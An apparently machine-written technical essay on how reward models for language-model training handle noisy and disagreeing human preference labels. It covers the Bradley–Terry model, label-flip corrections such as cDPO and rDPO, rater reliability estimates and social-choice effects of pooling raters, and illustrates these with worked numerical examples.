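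The last row shows that a risk-averse person who weighs all the outcomes and never uses the heuristic would produce nearly the same pattern as a heuristic user with noise in every comparison. The experiment therefore needs another problem that changes an aspect the heuristic ignores. Lowering the 85 in problem 1 to 65 reduces the expected-utility prediction from 83 to 46 percent but leaves every prediction based on the heuristic unchanged, including the one for switching rules.

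With about 40 choices per problem, a difference between 80 and 95 percent would be roughly twice its standard error. Six problems would then require about 240 choices per person. Using slightly different versions of each problem over several sessions would make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers or deliberately vary them. Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma, in *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, suggest calculating in advance how much a design's predictions change with each parameter. Here, this check would show that even a logit rule with a separate λ for each step could not distinguish coarse perception of probability from a low weight on it.

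## The case that standard reward models already handle rater noise

The standard reward model already allows for rater error, which it treats as less likely when the preference is stronger. Its choice rule, the Bradley–Terry model, is the same kind of logit rule that economists fit to choices between gambles. Developers can argue that this accounts for rater noise, and that another error term would add a hard-to-estimate parameter for little benefit. The argument is sound if all raters share one ranking of the answers and their mistakes are unrelated to what the answers say. It fails if mistakes favour a particular kind of answer, and it does not apply to raters who want different things.

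### Deriving the choice rule

Suppose two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, and a rater perceives these scores with random noise g₁ and g₂. The rater picks the answer with the higher sum of score and noise. If d = r₁ − r₂, the rater picks the first answer whenever g₂ is less than g₁ + d.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, make the usual assumption that the two noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)), and its density is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)). If g₁ has the value g, the chance that g₂ is less than g + d is exp(−e^(−g−d)). Averaging this over all values of g gives

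P(choose first) = ∫ e^(−g) exp(−e^(−g)) exp(−e^(−g−d)) dg = ∫ e^(−g) exp(−e^(−g)(1 + e^(−d))) dg

Substituting u = e^(−g) turns this into the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, so

P(choose first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the noise is τ times as large, the score difference d is divided by τ, and 1/τ is the consistency parameter λ. Dong and colleagues set τ to 1, which loses no generality because the scale of the scores and the amount of noise cannot be estimated separately from choices alone.

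To train the reward model, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices:

Loss = Σ ln(1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)))

Here r⁺ is the score of the answer the rater preferred, r⁻ is the score of the other, and the sum runs over all comparisons. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. A label that contradicts the scores therefore adds more to the loss, but it does not rule the model out.

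If raters pick the first answer 70 percent of the time, the loss for that pair is lowest when the reward gap between the answers is d = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If noisier raters with the same preference pick it only 60 percent of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41. The model has no separate parameter for noise because the size of the gaps already reflects it.

### Why random mistakes do little harm

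Raters may also make mistakes that have nothing to do with how close the answers are, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose a share p of raters would pick the first answer, and each label then has the same probability ε of being the opposite of what the rater intended. The share of labels for the first answer becomes

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This is the formula for a tremble. The distance from an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, but if ε is below one half, the majority stays on the same side. With ε = 0.20, the results are:

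| Share preferring the first answer | Share of labels after flips | Best score gap without flips | Best score gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The flips distort the scores by shrinking large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so the model understates strong preferences relative to weak ones. But the distortion is harmless if the score is only used to pick the better answer.

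Flips also make each label less informative. When two answers are nearly tied, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to identify the majority as reliably as without flips. That is 1.6 times as many for ε = 0.10, 2.8 times for 0.20 and 25 times for 0.40. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so the noise has to average out across similar pairs, through whatever features the reward model learns.

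### Tests with noisy labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how well more data compensates for noise. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and measured how highly the large model scored the chosen answers.

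With M comparisons, the gain over an average answer grew roughly in line with √(log M). Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6 percent of which differed from the noiseless ones. The trend persisted, but the curve fit slightly less well. It explained 95.1 percent of the variation in gains instead of 99.2 percent for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), and 96.3 percent instead of 98.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels require more samples before the noise averages out.

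This supports the case for adding no extra error term, but the researchers drew each noisy label from a Bradley–Terry model applied to the true scores, so the errors had exactly the form that the training loss assumes. The good fit also concerns only the shape of the trend, and a model trained on noisy labels could follow the same shape with smaller gains. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

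Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested a different form of noise by randomly reversing between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data. In the smaller model, reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61 percent with 30 percent reversed. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16 percent reversed labels in the smaller model and 33 percent in the larger one.

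Random flips shrank the gaps between scores, as a defender of the standard model would expect. If all the gaps shrink equally, a developer can compensate by giving the scores more weight when training the next model. But the flips also damaged the order of the scores, which the defender would expect them to preserve. Wu used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, which depends only on how the answers rank. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen answers improved on random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Random flips may leave the true majority preference unchanged, but a model trained on a limited number of labels can still misjudge which answer the majority prefers.

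Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This does not contradict the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, where a similar share of labels was wrong and the errors also fell mainly on close pairs, because Wu reversed every label on the closest pairs. A Bradley–Terry rater gets a close pair wrong at most half the time, so the labels still favor the correct response on average. Wu's result applies to raters who are consistently wrong on close pairs, which is much worse than being unsure about them.

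### How often raters contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of self-inconsistency. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before 68 percent of the time.

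The rate was 74 percent when raters had first called an answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". If error depends on the strength of a preference, we would expect a difference in this direction, but with only 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

If all the changes had been complete reversals, the true-and-error model would give an error rate of 0.20. The actual rate is probably lower, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. The researchers responded by keeping only the clear preferences, which removed noise but also evidence about answers that are almost equally good.

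A larger analysis, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), examined scores instead of choices. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard procedure for training a model with a reward model's scores.) It looked for cases in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, 20 percent of 683 such pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 29 percent of 281 such pairs, all for requests with the same meaning, differed by more than 15 points.

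These rates are not comparable with the 68 percent above, because someone whose scores drift by 20 points might still choose the same answer every time if the two answers appeared side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some responses reflect no preference at all, as with the reply to "Hello". This is a mild problem for a reward model if raters with no preference choose at random. Their labels then split evenly and pull the model's scores for the two answers together, which is the right result when nobody prefers either answer.

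Wu found that people often fail to notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty participants picked the better of two answers and then explained why, but four times each, the page showed them the answer they had rejected. They did not report 91 percent of the 200 swaps. This suggests that many of their preferences were weak, but it does not measure how often they would contradict themselves, because they saw only one answer after each swap and did not choose again.

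### How often raters disagree

Disagreement between raters is easier to measure, and researchers report it more often. Wu notes that researchers and raters agreed about 63 percent of the time on HH-RLHF in 2022. The answers they compared came from much older systems, and newer studies show that agreement varies widely with the task.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has the largest of these samples. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Agreement was highest for law and science and lowest for the arts and daily life. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three people compared replies in the same conversations. Agreement between any two of them ranged from 49 to 63 percent,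 hardly better than chance.

Rates also depend on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44 percent of the time, but they preferred opposite ideas only 10 percent of the time. In the other cases, one of them saw a tie. If the researchers had not allowed ties, some of these cases would have looked like opposing preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when forced choices can distinguish lasting differences between people from ties they had no way to express.

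All of these figures reflect both differences in preference and each rater's own inconsistency. Two people with identical preferences who each err 20 percent of the time will agree on only 68 percent of comparisons. The experts' 71.4 percent agreement could equally come from people who all prefer the same reports but err 17 percent of the time, or from people who never err but have different tastes.

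Having several raters repeat comparisons can separate random error from stable differences between raters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes such a test on a related task, rating the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again with the answers in reverse order, their rating never changed by more than one point. Raters agreed with each other much less, scoring 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the variation therefore seems to have come from stable differences in how people judged meaning. Preferences may behave differently, but the result shows that low agreement need not mean careless raters.

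*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* sets too strict a limit when it treats the experts' 71.4 percent as the practical maximum for any model trained on their labels. Its own method reached 65.7 percent, so this limit would leave little room for a better account of noise to help. A model can exceed the limit because it only has to predict the more popular report, and much the same is true of the limit that Sifar and Srivastava set for models of gambles. If every pair split the experts about 83 to 17, two experts would agree about 71 percent of the time, while a perfect model would match an expert about 83 percent of the time.

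Averaging over raters produces a stable score. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates the reliability of ratings of text at 0.24 for one rater and 0.74 for the average of a panel, on a scale where 1 means no noise. By the standard formula for averages, these figures imply a panel of about nine people. For audio, the figures are 0.31 and 0.81. A stable average is valuable if all the raters are trying to judge the same thing, but otherwise it is a precise estimate of a compromise between them.

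### Mistakes that favour one kind of answer

The argument about random flips assumes that raters are equally likely to err in either direction. Suppose that, after careful reading, 55 percent of raters would prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with a hidden flaw. Most raters are in a hurry. Of those who would prefer the short answer, 40 percent mistakenly pick the long one, while only 5 percent of the others make the opposite mistake. The short answer then gets

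0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.35

of the labels. Both error rates are below one half, yet together they reverse the majority. More data would only make the reward model more certain that the flawed answer is better, and it could learn from many such pairs that length is a virtue.

Wu's experiment suggests that reward models easily come to rely on length when labels are noisy. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 after Wu reversed half of them at random. The reversals did not favour long answers, so the correlation rose without any bias in the added noise.

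There is some evidence that inconsistency in real ratings leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Excluding the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common average.

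The link may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It also matters less for comparisons. A rater whose harm ratings are all 13 points too low will still pick the less harmful of two answers, because both ratings shift by the same amount. Inconsistent raters' leniency would be a problem for a reward model only if it were greater for some kinds of answer than others. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

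A rater's state could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption that raters vary randomly around a stable preference with the hypothesis that changes in their state while they work shift the labels systematically. Fatigue would distort the ranking if it led raters to prefer whatever is easiest to read, but not if it led them to click at random.

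### Pooling people who want different things

A standard reward model can handle raters who share a ranking but apply it with different levels of care, as long as careful and careless raters see the same mix of answers. Each rater then favours the better answer on average, so the pooled labels do too. The same isn't true of raters with different rankings, because the pooled labels can contradict some of their rankings even when nobody makes a mistake.

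Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a theorem about reward models trained on pooled labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. If the model can give each answer any score and has unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn answers to one prompt, it ranks the answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule, a voting method studied in social choice theory, the field concerned with how groups combine individual preferences.

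Suppose 60 percent of raters rank a brief answer first, a thorough one second and a rambling one third. The other 40 percent want detail, so they rank the thorough answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one third.

| | Against brief | Against thorough | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Thorough | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

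The thorough answer gets the highest score, although most people prefer the brief one to it. The fitted model predicts that the brief answer will beat the thorough one 42 percent of the time, but it actually does so 60 percent of the time. Random flips do not change the ranking, because they turn each average a into ε + (1 − 2ε)a. The standard model is therefore robust to error here, but the ranking it preserves is the result of a particular voting rule.

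This result is not necessarily bad. The thorough answer is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. Developers have usually not chosen between these views, because they treated fitting scores as a statistical problem.

Some of them unintentionally change the rule by collecting several labels for each pair and keeping only the majority verdict. This is a sensible way to remove noise if all raters share a ranking and err less than half the time. In the example, however, the brief answer wins both of its majority contests, so it now comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which counts how many contests each answer wins. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups.

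The winner also depends on which answers the developer samples. If the set contained four nearly identical versions of the brief answer instead of one, each version would win 54 percent of its comparisons on average, and the thorough answer would win 52 percent. The brief answer would then come first under the Borda rule too, although nobody's preferences had changed. This is a practical concern because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

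*PEBS* (2026) makes a related objection, that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who may not correspond to any real person. In some cases, no set of scores can describe even the average. Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Three equally large groups of raters with different rankings can produce this pattern. A single rater could also produce it by comparing one aspect at a time, as the priority heuristic does with gambles, and sometimes making errors.

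To match these shares, each answer would have to score ln 2, or 0.69, more than the next one in the cycle. The three gaps would then add up to 2.08, but the gaps around a cycle always add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, however many labels it is trained on.

Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed representation of the answers improves the fit by letting the reward model distinguish answers it would otherwise have to score alike, but can also reveal more cycles that no scores can fit. In experiments with synthetic data and with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Adding an error rate would not resolve such conflicts between groups, because they can arise even when every rater correctly reports a settled preference.

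## The case for explicit noise terms in reward models

The standard reward model allows for rater errors when two answers are close in quality. It has no term for a rater who clicks the wrong button, works carelessly or regularly misjudges one aspect of the answers, so it can only fit such labels by changing the scores. Researchers have proposed adding explicit noise terms. In some proposals the noise is the same for every label, and in others it depends on the rater, the comparison or the aspect being judged. The more detailed proposals can match human error more closely, but they need labels that most developers do not collect.

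### One error rate for every label

An early reward model already had a noise term. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short film clips of an AI agent's behaviour and trained a reward model on their choices. They used the Bradley–Terry rule but assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this amounts to a constant error of 0.05 on top of the logistic rule. If d is the score gap in favour of the first option,

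P(choose first) = 0.90 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 0.05

The extra term matters most when a label strongly contradicts the scores. Suppose the model scores one answer 5 points above another and a rater picks the lower one. Under the plain rule, the loss is 5.01 and its gradient, which determines how strongly the label affects the scores, is 0.99, almost the maximum of 1. With the 10 percent term, the loss is 2.88 and the gradient is only 0.11, so the label hardly changes the scores. The term makes less difference on closer pairs. If the gap is 1 point, the gradient falls only from 0.73 to 0.61.

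An explicit noise term helps if a rater mislabels a pair by accident, but not if the model's scores are wrong. If a reward model has mistakenly learned to score long answers 5 points higher than short ones, the labels that could correct it would have almost no effect on training.

Most of the recent work on wrong labels concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. An answer's score depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The loss for a comparison is still ℓ(d) = ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the gap between the two answers' scores, so the same corrections apply.

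Eric Mitchell's 2023 version, cDPO, uses label smoothing. It counts each label as mostly a vote for the chosen answer and partly a vote for the rejected one:

Loss = (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d)

Including an assumed label error rate ε in the loss stops the reward model from widening the gap between two answers' rewards without limit. Even if every rater picks the same answer, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 for ε = 0.05.

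In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed rDPO, which subtracts the second term instead of adding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

Loss = ((1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a rater prefers the first answer but records the opposite with probability ε. When the loss is averaged over both possible labels, the ℓ(−d) terms cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)ℓ(d) / (1 − 2ε). This equals ℓ(d), the loss for a label without errors.

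The table below compares the four losses for ε = 0.05. The last column assumes that 90 percent of raters prefer the first answer, so 86 percent of the labels favour it after slips.

| Loss | Loss when a label contradicts a gap of 5 | Gradient for that label | Best gap when 90% prefer the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.01 | 0.99 | 1.82 |
| Constant error added to the choice rule | 2.88 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
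| Label smoothing | 4.76 | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| Noise-corrected | 5.28 | 1.05 | 2.20 |

Without slips, the best gap would be 2.20. The constant error term and the noise-corrected loss both recover it, but label smoothing ends up further away than the standard loss because it further dilutes labels already diluted by slips. The noise-corrected loss is right only on average, because it relies on errors cancelling over many labels, and it gives a single contradictory label slightly more influence than the standard loss does.

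This may explain the results of a test in *CompassDPO* (2026), which randomly reversed 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the training labels in a set of safety comparisons. Every method did worse as more labels were reversed. Label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss slowed the decline, but both still did noticeably worse at the higher rates. The paper's own method did best at every rate. It limits updates that conflict with the model's current score gaps, which reduces the influence of individual labels.

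Developers also have to choose ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real noise. The 63 percent agreement between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF would imply an error rate of about 0.25 if all the disagreement came from equally frequent, independent errors. That range therefore fits the dataset only if some of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference.

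Newer methods try to assess each label separately. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes several. ROPO alternates between training and filtering out suspect labels, R3M treats wrong labels as rare outliers, and PerpCorrect looks for wrong labels by comparing how improbable the two answers are under a language model. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, then reinforces, reverses or neutralises it accordingly. Its average win rate across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark was the highest of the robust methods compared.

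Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, keep full weight on labels that match the model's ranking and reduce the weight of some that don't. When they reversed 10 to 30 percent of the labels, the win rate did not fall as the share grew, and it exceeded that of ordinary DPO with the original labels. This suggests that the gain came from more than undoing the reversals. The original labels may have contained errors, or the weights may have helped in some other way.

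A shared weakness of these methods is that the model being trained affects which of its own training labels are trusted. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the true preferences in a simplified setting, but they assume that the first fit already points in the right direction.

### A reliability for each rater

Raters differ in care and expertise, so a single error rate will be too high for some and too low for others. The simplest remedy gives each rater a consistency parameter β, which plays the same role as λ in choices between gambles. For a score gap of 1, a rater with β = 2 picks the better answer 88 percent of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 only 62 percent. The model then learns less from the second rater's labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists several studies that use such a parameter. It also points out the main limitation,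 that each rater's β is the same in all contexts. A programmer may judge code very well but medical advice poorly.

Estimating reliability is easiest when several people label the same comparisons. Suppose three raters have error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃, each comparison has one right answer, and their errors are independent. If the first two agree with probability a₁₂, then

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

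Suppose the first and second raters agree 86 percent of the time, the first and third 68 percent, and the second and third 66 percent. The products (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ), each equal to twice the agreement rate minus 1, are then 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.81, so the first rater's error rate is 0.05. The same steps give 0.10 for the second and 0.30 for the third. With only the first two raters, we couldn't determine their error rates, because 86 percent agreement could also come from two people who each err about 8 percent of the time.

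The natural weight for each label is ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the rater's error rate. This gives 2.94 for the first rater, 2.20 for the second and 0.85 for the third. If the second and third raters pick one answer and the first picks the other, their combined weight of 3.05 barely exceeds the first rater's. Based on the labels alone, their answer has a 52 or 53 percent chance of being right, but a simple majority vote would treat it as certain.

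*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a more detailed version. Raters can prefer either answer or call a tie, and the method estimates a three-by-three table for each rater, giving the probability of each response for each true preference. The table can show that a rater overuses ties or favours the first answer shown. Since the true preferences are unknown, the method alternates between inferring them from the current tables and updating the tables to match.

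Many datasets do not support estimates for individual raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that rater identifiers are not reliably available, and without them a developer cannot tell which labels came from the same person. The estimates will also be erratic if each rater has labelled only a few comparisons. *PEBS* deals with this by pulling each rater's calibration towards the group's, as hierarchical estimates do for people who choose between gambles. It still needs stable identifiers.

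*RE-PO* (2025) tests reliability estimates on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified raters. The method starts from an assumed average reliability and revises each rater's value during training. Even when this average was set as high as 0.95 or 0.99, a group of raters ended up with clearly lower values. The researchers conclude that the method identifies noisy raters.

The test shows that the low values were not just a product of the starting assumption, but it does not establish that these raters were careless. RE-PO lowers a rater's estimated reliability when their labels keep contradicting the preferences the model is learning, which would also happen to someone with unusual but settled preferences.

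Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring raters partly by whether they agree with themselves. Their reliability score can combine consistency over time, across different wordings and across different answer orders. A developer would multiply each rater's contribution to the loss by this score. In principle this is fairer to people with unusual preferences, but it requires repeating questions. The weighting could also shift the results, since the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave systematically lower harm ratings than the others.

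### Noise that depends on the comparison

Even careful raters find some pairs hard to judge. The Bradley–Terry rule already covers pairs that are hard because the answers are almost equally good. A pair can also be hard when one answer is much better, for instance when its advantage is a correct proof that few raters can follow. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) handles this by letting the probability of a reversed label vary between comparisons, whereas cDPO uses the same probability, ε, for all of them.

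In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) discard suspect labels instead of estimating these probabilities. Their reward model learns from labels on single answers, such as helpful or unhelpful. They match the labelled answers with the model's predictions using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two items is small if the texts are similar in meaning and the predicted score fits the label.

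Matching every label would let the wrong ones distort the result, so Pan and colleagues match only a fixed share of them. With an estimated noise rate of 20 percent, they keep the 80 percent that match most closely and leave out the rest. If an answer is labelled harmful but very similar answers are labelled harmless, its label will probably be left out.

To estimate the noise rate, they used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which a classifier's predictions contradict:

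| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These figures, which Pan and colleagues take as evidence that noise is pervasive in preference data, measure how often a label went against a classifier. This may happen because the rater slipped or had unusual preferences, or because the classifier was poor. The figures do not measure error or disagreement between raters, because no rater repeated a judgement and the estimate did not compare different raters on the same item.

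The 47.77 percent figure for SHP is especially doubtful, since random guessing would contradict about half the labels. If that share of labels really were randomly reversed, a developer would need about 500 times as many labels as with clean data to settle a close comparison. Judging one answer at a time may also inflate the figures for comparison datasets, since an ordinary answer can rightly beat a bad one and lose to a good one.

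To test their method, Pan and colleagues chose the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, treated the original labels as correct, and reversed 20 percent of those used for training. Compared with standard training, the method reduced the average squared error on the unaltered test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best rival scored 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so discarding or correcting labels helped, but optimal transport improved little on the other methods.

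The method assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar answers more than wrong labels do. Hurried raters who always prefer long answers with a hidden flaw would violate this assumption. Their mistakes would agree with one another, so the method would keep them.

A developer can also ask raters how strong each preference is. If 60 percent of raters choose an answer, they may have a weak preference or be careless. If most of them also say the answer is much better, carelessness becomes the more likely explanation. But people use rating scales differently, so Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger.

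If a rater prefers answer A to B more strongly than C to D, the score gap between A and B should be larger than the gap between C and D. The training loss subtracts the second gap from the first. If the gaps are 3 and 1, the loss for A and B is ln(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.13 instead of ln(1 + e^(−3)) = 0.05, so training continues to widen the first gap. This gives the model evidence about preference strength that does not come from how often raters choose each answer, though it does not add an error rate.

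Chittepu and colleagues used AI judgements instead of human raters. They first used the AI-written scores in UltraFeedback to determine which preference was stronger. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored their system's responses higher than those of ordinary DPO 62.4 percent of the time. A version of DPO that used the score differences won 61.3 percent of the time, a gap within the margin of uncertainty. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger, the figures were 62.2 and 56.9 percent. The second result is more impressive, but it doesn't show that people can make these judgements reliably.

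Chittepu and colleagues also tested the method with simulated errors that were more common when two preferences were similar in strength. Win rates stayed at about 56 percent as the noise increased and reached 59 percent at the highest level. They regard this as robustness, but the noise at that level was extreme. UltraFeedback scores run from 1 to 10. If the gaps are differences between these scores, even two gaps that differed by 8 points would be ranked correctly only 62 percent of the time. A method that does just as well with such labels cannot have been learning much from the more accurate labels in the same test.

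Other researchers use the model's own probabilities to measure difficulty. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model for chatbots that play fictional characters. It adjusts the required reward gap between two answers according to how much more probability the model assigns to the preferred one. It reports 13 percent better preference rankings than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The method needs no extra labels, but the adjustment will be misleading if the model is confident for bad reasons.

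*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) models ambiguity as randomness in the scores. Each answer's score comes from a set of random factors, and the model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over their possible values. As a rough illustration, a fixed gap of 2 between two scores gives the higher-scoring answer a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If the gap varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 0.78. The model can thus make a less certain prediction for one pair than for another without assuming that anybody reversed a label.

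### Errors that differ between aspects

None of these terms accounts for raters who judge one aspect well and another badly. Suppose a group of raters cares equally about accuracy and tone, but misjudges which answer is more accurate 35 percent of the time and which has the better tone only 10 percent of the time.

When two answers differ only in accuracy, the more accurate one gets 65 percent of the labels. When they differ only in tone, the one with better tone gets 90 percent. A standard reward model turns these shares into score gaps of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, so it gives tone about 3.5 times as much weight as accuracy.

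When one answer is more accurate and the other has the better tone, the model predicts that 83 percent of raters will choose the one with the better tone, even though raters who judged both aspects correctly would have no reason to favour either. A language model trained on these scores would learn to sacrifice accuracy for tone.

A single error rate makes the distortion worse. With ε = 0.05, the corrected shares are 67 percent for accuracy and 94 percent for tone. The score gaps become 0.69 and 2.83, so tone gets 4.1 times the weight of accuracy. The correction widens the tone gap more because it treats as slips half of the 10 percent of labels that went against the better tone.

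The right correction would use a separate error rate for each aspect. But as with money and probability in gambles, a developer cannot tell from the choices alone whether raters misjudge accuracy or care less about it. The developer could find out by giving some raters a list of the factual mistakes in each answer. If those raters chose the more accurate answer 90 percent of the time, up from 65, most of the original difference would have been due to error.

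Raters may also consider the aspects one at a time instead of weighing them together. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2017) offers a way to model this. It adds a constant error to take-the-best, using a single ε for the whole heuristic rather than one for each aspect. In this model, the person guesses if no aspect distinguishes the options.

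The model has to learn the order of the aspects, the preferred direction on each, and the error rate ε. It starts with a uniform prior over orders, directions and values of ε between 0 and 0.5. It then scores each combination of order and directions by its average likelihood over all values of ε. Suppose a rater compares 20 pairs of answers. Checking accuracy first would match 16 of the choices, and checking tone first would match 13. The average likelihood is about 18 times higher for accuracy first, so if these were the only two possibilities, accuracy first would have a probability of about 95 percent.

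Two aspects give only eight combinations to compare, but nine give more than 185 million, so the analysis uses a sampling method that concentrates on the promising ones. An extended version of the model also learns how large a difference must be before the person acts on it, much like the thresholds in the priority heuristic.

The second half of the paper uses this model to learn what a simulated person valued. The true value of an option was a weighted sum of two features, with weights of 1 and 0.8. The simulated person knew these weights but compared options by take-the-best. The learner had to estimate the weights from two direct measurements of value and all the pairwise comparisons among ten options.

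Peltola and colleagues compared two learners that both assumed an unknown constant error rate. One assumed that the person chose using take-the-best, and the other assumed that the person compared the true values. The first learner narrowed down the weights from the comparisons, while the second placed most of the probability on incorrect weights.

The error rate could not make up for the wrong core model because the mistakes were systematic. When the first feature differed enough, the second had no influence on the choice, however much the person valued it. A learner that assumed people weigh both features and make random errors would tend to wrongly treat this as evidence about the weights. A rater who checks accuracy first and looks at tone only to break ties could cause the same problem in a standard reward model without making any random errors.

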